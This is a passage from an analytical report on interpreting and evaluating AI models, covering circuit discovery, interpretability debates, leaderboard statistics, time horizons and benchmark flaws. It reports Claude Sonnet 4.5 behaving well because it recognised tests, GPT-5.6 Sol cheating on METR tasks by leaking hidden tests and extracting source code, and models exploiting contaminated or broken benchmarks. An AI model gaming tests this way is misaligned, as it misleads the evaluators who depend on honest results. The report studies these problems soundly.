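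The methods do find something real, since 27.5% of pairs of equal-sized circuits led to different statements, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Mahale's study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task, and Mahale had registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but not yet run it. The study varies the settings mechanically, whereas a careful analyst would test a circuit with further interventions, as Nikankin and colleagues did with individual heuristics. The study is good evidence that the output of a circuit-finding program should not be taken as an explanation by itself, but much weaker evidence about what a longer investigation could establish.

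### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A rule such as always reporting the smallest circuit that works would not always settle such disagreements, because circuits can tie for smallest, as they do in the XOR network. Finding even one smallest circuit can also take an impractical amount of computation, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

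In a network made only of MLPs, with each neuron treated as a unit, a "sufficient" circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the others are switched off. A network of 40 neurons has about a trillion subsets, and each additional neuron doubles the number. The difficulty is finding a small sufficient circuit without trying a large share of these subsets.

For a single input, finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The task is harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposal may then be impractical. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ cases to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains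 why circuits that look faithful on a test set sometimes fail on other inputs.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, no efficient method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Several related tasks are also hard, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set to patch so that the network gives a chosen answer.

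A weaker goal is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit "quasi-minimal" if it is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. One can find such a circuit by switching off neurons one after another until the answer changes, then restoring the last one. In the XOR network with A = 0 and B = 1, removing "B only", "A only", "AND" and "OR" in that order leaves "OR" as the circuit. Reversing the order leaves "B only". Both results are correct and differ only because of the order of removal.

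Adolfi and colleagues note that a well-known automated method, which removes a component whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour, is suited to this weaker goal but unlikely to achieve the harder ones. They offer this as one reason such methods produce different results with different settings. Mahale used another family of methods, but those are also fast and not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

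These are worst-case results, so they show that no efficient method works for all networks, but a particular network may still be easy to analyse. Nanda and colleagues found a compact algorithm for modular addition by studying the network's structure, without searching through subsets of neurons. Trained networks might generally have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The single-input version can also be translated into satisfiability, a well-studied logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite these obstacles.

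The hardness results therefore don't rule out understanding a network, but they give reason to doubt that a fast, general-purpose program can find the best circuit for every behaviour. They also don't cover the other half of the task, working out what the circuit's neurons do.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network through its internal components and their interactions. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has long doubted that it will succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that very many weak interactions produce the behaviour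 of such systems, and that scientists do better by studying higher-level patterns.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A shorter description inevitably omits the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a convincing argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, which few researchers now expect to do. It is less convincing about single behaviours, since the formula for the modular addition network fits on one line and is right for every pair of numbers. The point about unusual cases is better supported, because the labels on Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons did not show which problems the model would get wrong.

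The essay's remaining argument is based on the field's record, whose returns it calls "roughly nonexistent". One example is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. In another, a team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, but found that the components they had identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. The essay also counts the failure of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output. That failure is poor evidence against circuits, because saliency maps do not describe a mechanism at all.

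The authors still want researchers to study a network's internals. They favor "representation engineering", which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. So they disagree with mechanistic researchers mostly about the scale at which to look.

### Google DeepMind's change of aims

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. The team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own and others'. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was the first author of the study that worked out how a network does modular addition.

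The post lists several obstacles. One is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. Another is self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher removes one, much as the XOR network still works without its OR neuron. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern systems also write out long chains of reasoning, call external tools and take many turns, so an explanation of a single pass through the layers covers only a small part of what they do.

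Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into many features, each meant to represent one concept. The features never add up exactly to the original activations, and researchers had measured progress by how small they could make the error. The team came to doubt this measure because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. When it tested the tools on practical problems, the results were disappointing. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, which proved largely false. The features were useful mainly for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

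Google DeepMind now recommends judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. One such task is to discover the hidden goal of a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour. Nanda (2025) presents the same approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers can use a proxy task to choose between explanations that are equally faithful to the outputs, by testing which one helps solve the problem. But the most helpful explanation may still be wrong about the mechanism, and Google DeepMind warns in its post that a method can exploit the quirks of a proxy without solving the underlying problem.

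In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to the change, arguing that major scientific advances usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind had not ruled out full reverse-engineering, calling it "one bet among several" and saying that it might yet succeed with more time and investment.

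### The defence of mechanistic explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the original goal of recovering an explanation that already exists in the network, rather than merely inventing one that fits its outputs. They call this the network's "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how it computes its outputs from its learned internal structures. They argue that a network that answers correctly on new data must have picked up some of the regularities in its training data, and that anything regular has a shorter description.

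This allows a stricter standard than the one the XOR circuits met. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer. By this stricter standard, neither of the two small XOR circuits fully explains the network, because the network also uses the neurons that each one leaves out. The standard eliminates many rival explanations, but not all of them. For example, "either, but not both" and "count the ones" describe the same OR and AND neurons and match every activation equally well.

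Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has only one ur-explanation. Even if they are right, people will need different versions of that explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what the person wants to use the explanation for. Someone who has to guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust its tone. They also accept that some networks may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and that an explanation of a model may not explain a system that combines the model with tools or other models.

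Their defence depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if this conjecture is false. The evidence for it comes mostly from small networks and narrow tasks, so Hendrycks could accept nearly everything else in their argument and still expect mechanistic interpretability to fail on frontier models.

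### What partial understanding has achieved

The best reply to Hendrycks's claim about returns is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Before the release, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that the developer does not want, and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

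A team led by Jack Lindsey then altered the model's activations. The researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some concept. One can obtain such a vector by running the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

v = h(prompt suggesting a test) − h(prompt suggesting real use)

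The researcher subtracts a multiple of v from the model's activations while it works on a new task. When this weakened the model's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The researchers had no complete account of how the model recognised a test, and they did not need one. The most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better. This supports Hendrycks as much as it contradicts him, since steering is close to the representation engineering he recommends. Google DeepMind also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but not all of them brought out the bad behaviour. Steering can also have side effects, so the 8% may not be the rate at which the unaltered model would misbehave in real use.

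Sparse autoencoders have also led to unexpected findings. Researchers studying why models make things up found features that seemed to be active when the model recognised a name it had learned facts about. When they adjusted these features, the model made up answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or said "I don't know" to simple questions. These predictable changes in the model's answers make the finding convincing, which a catalogue of features alone would not have done.

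Another project studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. The researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from, and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well, so they suspected that it could already reconsider but hadn't learned when to. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer it into reconsidering. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, although no one had traced the circuit that does the reconsidering.

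## How can capability be ranked from outputs alone?

The simplest way to rank two models without knowing their circuits is to count their correct answers. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 82%. How strongly this suggests that B is better depends on how easily chance could produce a gap of 2 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question gives a much clearer answer than comparing their totals.

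### Two models on the same questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have used. A model's score then has a standard error, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the score the model would get on the whole set. For answers marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

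where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. That gives 1.26 percentage points for A and 1.21 for B. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.26² + 1.21²), or 1.75 points. The gap of 2 points is only 1.1 times as large, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four.

But the models answered the same questions. Suppose their results were as follows.

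| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 20 |
| A wrong | 40 | 160 |

The models both succeeded or both failed on 940 questions, so the gap comes entirely from the other 60. B answered 40 of those correctly and A answered the other 20. The standard error of the paired gap is about √60 / 1,000, or 0.77 points, so the gap is now 2.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred.

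Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes. In general,

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. Here r is 0.81. If it were 0, the models would disagree on about 308 questions instead of 60, and pairing would gain nothing.

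A test can also provide less information than its number of questions suggests. The reading test DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one of the company's models when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages. Such underestimates seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

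Sampling a model's answers adds more noise. *evalci* (2026) points out that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the results. In his example, where the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the choice of questions still matters. He advises against using greedy decoding to reduce this noise, because it turns a 51% chance of answering correctly into a certainty and so exaggerates the differences between questions.

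Comparing more than two models also raises the risk of finding false differences. Six models make fifteen pairs, so if all six were equally good and an analyst accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm on each pair, the analyst would find 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and applies it to six that had answered the same 1,497 questions. It concludes that claims about which model beats which hold up only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing of answers by question and the number of comparisons.

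### Ratings from people's choices

Many requests, such as for a poem or advice, have no answer key. For these, evaluators can ask people which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023 and now called Arena, does this on a large scale. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation.

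A model's share of wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, since it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 comes from the Elo scale used in chess. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula depends only on differences between ratings, so Arena had to fix one model's rating, and it set Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114.

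| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each model. If A writes better poems and C writes better code, their ratings will depend on how many visitors ask for poems and how many ask for code.

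A lead of a few points means very little. Two models 10 points apart would need about 4,600 head-to-head votes, with no ties, before the leader's advantage was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that did most to keep one model above another, deleted them and recalculated the ratings. Deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose which votes to delete. Losing so few at random would rarely change the leader. The result mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied, so it did not matter which came first.

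Huang and colleagues found the ranking from another test, MT-bench, much more stable. They attribute this to its expert judges and carefully prepared prompts. They also found that rankings in which a language model chose between the answers, instead of a person, were no more or less fragile than those based on public votes.

### Style and votes

Voters may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to measure this on the site's own data by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the calculation becomes

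log-odds that A beats B = b_A − b_B + g × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Here b is a model's strength and g is the effect of length, and the program estimates both from the votes. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it proportional, so twenty extra tokens matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headings, bold type and lists.

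Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. This at least partly explains why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high, which many users had wondered about.

Tone also matters. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. When they adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

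The adjusted rankings aren't necessarily correct. Both groups warn that they only observed votes and did not run an experiment. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so adjusting for length may take away credit that a model deserves. An experiment that showed visitors the same content at different lengths could separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Someone choosing a chatbot for conversation may also reasonably care about tone, and the unadjusted ranking would then be closer to what they want.

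### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer that tests many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best result will get an inflated rating, even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., April 2025) reported that this was happening on Chatbot Arena. In battles sampled from January to March, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

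"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test of how much luck affects scores on Chatbot Arena. The team submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper acknowledges that many members of the team work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

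Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the highest of many scores is exploiting that noise. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle how much this raises a score. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and Arena objected that the result depends on a spread the researchers picked arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

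By a rough calculation, Arena's figure is much closer to the truth. The margin of error on the identical copies was about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high on average. With three times as many votes, the excess would fall to about 12. That is enough to gain several places near the top of the table, but it is far less than 100 points.

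New votes after the release correct this kind of error, but not the advantage of a version that pleases voters more without being more capable. Arena described Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the site separately.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train for the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how humans would vote. The experiment still shows that training can improve a model on questions like Arena's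 without improving it much at anything else.

Arena has since changed its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the version they tested is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Developers may still test several versions and see the results privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but a score from before the release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules deal with luck and with swapped models, but a developer can still train the model it releases to win votes.

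### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, have an answer key, but each covers a narrow range of difficulty. Strong models all score close to 100% on an easy benchmark, and weak models all score close to zero on a hard one. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, so two models may have no benchmark in common.

Item response models, which psychologists first developed for examinations, address both problems. The simplest, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. The probability that the model succeeds is

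P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is 1 unit higher than the difficulty, and 98% of the time if it is 4 units higher. Apart from the choice of units, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a task in place of one of the players.

Suppose that three models have taken two tests, and that all the questions within a test are equally hard.

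| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Model B | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| Model C | not taken | 50% | 1 |

Model B took both tests and did worse on Test 2, so Test 2 is 1 unit harder. Models A and C are each 1 unit above B, so they are equally capable, even though they have never answered the same question and their raw scores differ by 23 points.

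Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates model abilities and benchmark difficulties together. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, yet the estimated abilities rise roughly linearly over time. This is mild evidence that the scale measures something real, since a meaningless scale probably wouldn't rise steadily.

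The Epoch Capabilities Index publishes these estimates on a more convenient scale. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, general knowledge, writing and agentic tasks. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, such as from different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. This suits a measure of capability, which is what a model can do under favourable conditions. But a model tested in many settings has more chances of a lucky score than one tested once.

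*Messier* (2026) checked Epoch's ranking by fitting the Rasch formula to a separate collection of results with a different mix of benchmarks. The two rankings largely agreed on the 74 models that appear in both, so the ranking does not depend entirely on Epoch's selection of tests.

The main weakness, shared with the arena ratings, is that one number has to describe each model. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing can get the same index as one that is average at both. The index predicts a model's score on a new benchmark well only if models that are strong in one field are usually strong in the others. It also needs tasks near the model's level, because when a model succeeds 98% of the time, we can learn little from its few failures about how far it exceeds what the test requires.

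### Task length as a measure of difficulty

An index of 150 has no meaning outside the scale. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, uses a measure with a more familiar unit. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and treats that time as the task's difficulty. It then fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

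where t is the human time, k determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks, and h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 2 hours would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes the length of the task for a person, and as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that the model can work for that long.

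This scale also depends on having tasks of the right difficulty. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR therefore regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

The scoring rule can matter even more than the supply of tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three times, treating these attempts differently each time.

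| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Each of the three options has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend instead.

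The choice of rule can even decide which of two models is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's best estimate is below 16 hours under the standard rule and far above it under either of the other rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the standard-rule estimate as roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR says the wording of the instructions probably affects how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could also change the result.

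More routine scoring rules can also go wrong. Until October 2026, Arena used fixed rules to decide when an agent had made a mistake in running a command. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that these rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed some real errors. Arena replaced them with a language model that takes each command's purpose into account, so agents' scores can change even when their recorded commands stay the same.

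### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score compares how many actions the system needs with how many people need. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort.

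| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they retain for the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working from it. At low effort, the choice of harness changes the same model's score by 80 points. Runs in the Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level.

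OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra make it believable.

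Some news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI argues that a comparison should use the settings that developers use in their products. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and now publishes both scores. OpenAI has the better case for customers choosing a product, since they will get its memory features too. A shared interface seems fairer for comparing models, but it isn't entirely neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it may handicap them more than models trained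 differently. Either way, the score depends on the model, harness and scoring rule together, so a ranking of models is reliable only if a different harness or scoring rule would not change the order.

### Faulty and leaked questions

A careful comparison can still give the wrong answer if the questions are bad. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model is given a description of a bug and has to write a fix, which is then checked with hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experienced engineers had checked every problem, and developers widely adopted it as a measure of coding ability.

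By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as, in one case, a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

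The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems and comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If no model could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models were already at 81%, so the remaining gap is a poor measure of their ability.

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or their answers during training. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had judged almost impossible. For one problem, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting had been added in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem and test how much they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact official fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment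 word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix when given little more than a problem's ID.

GPT-5 had the official answers when it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The audit shows that all three models had been exposed to some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points each gained as a result. Contamination wouldn't change the ranking if it added the same amount to every score, but it probably doesn't, because companies train on different data. Pairing can't correct for this when only one of the two models has been exposed to a question.

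OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

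These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the successes must have come from broken ones. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete correction could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied the corrections from the projects' own records of past changes.

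## Do systems with the same score make the same mistakes?

Two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly may miss the same questions or entirely different ones. This matters when one model checks another's work, because a checker with the same blind spots will miss the errors. Counting how often the models agree is a poor way to measure whether they make the same mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

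### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items. They count two systems as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If the systems' errors were independent, the share of questions on which they agree would be about

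expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. The chance-adjusted agreement is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. κ is about 0 when the systems err independently and 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. A negative κ means that the systems tend to fail on different questions.

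If two models each score 90% on 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be right on 81% of the questions and both to be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead shared 70 of their 100 errors, they would agree on 94%.

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | 870 | 30 |
| Model 1 wrong | 30 | 70 |

The two models agree on 94% of the questions, so κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Chance cannot explain this, because two models with independent errors would share only about 10 errors, and their κ would fall between −0.06 and 0.06 about 95% of the time.

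The models that scored 80% and 82% in the earlier pairing example also agreed on 94% of questions, but their κ is 0.81 because less accurate models agree less often by chance.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. If one model scores 90% and the other 50%, they can agree on at most 60% of the questions, and κ cannot exceed 0.2. A low value for such a pair is weak evidence that their mistakes differ.

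### Which wrong answer, and with what probability

This version of κ treats two failures as agreement even if one model chose option B and the other chose D. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend it to take account of the answer chosen and the probability behind it. Their measure is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps the formula for κ but changes both inputs:

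observed = average over questions of [p₁(a)p₂(a) + p₁(b)p₂(b) + …]

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the first model gives to option a, m is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The factor 1/(n − 1) comes from assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

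Suppose the 1,000 questions had four options each and both models were always certain of their answers. If they chose the same wrong answer on 40 of their 70 shared errors, they would agree on 91% of the questions, compared with the 81.3% expected by chance, and the score would fall from 0.67 to 0.52. Researchers can treat every answer as certain in this way when a provider doesn't disclose log-probabilities, but they lose information. If one model gives an option a probability of 0.49 and the other gives it 0.51, the models are nearly identical even though their top answers differ.

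Because CAPA uses probabilities, two identical models can have a CAPA of 0. If two copies of a model give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question, their observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is also the value the formula gives for independent models. CAPA measures whether errors fall in the same places, not whether two models are identical. It also tends to be higher for confident models.

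### Similarity and capability

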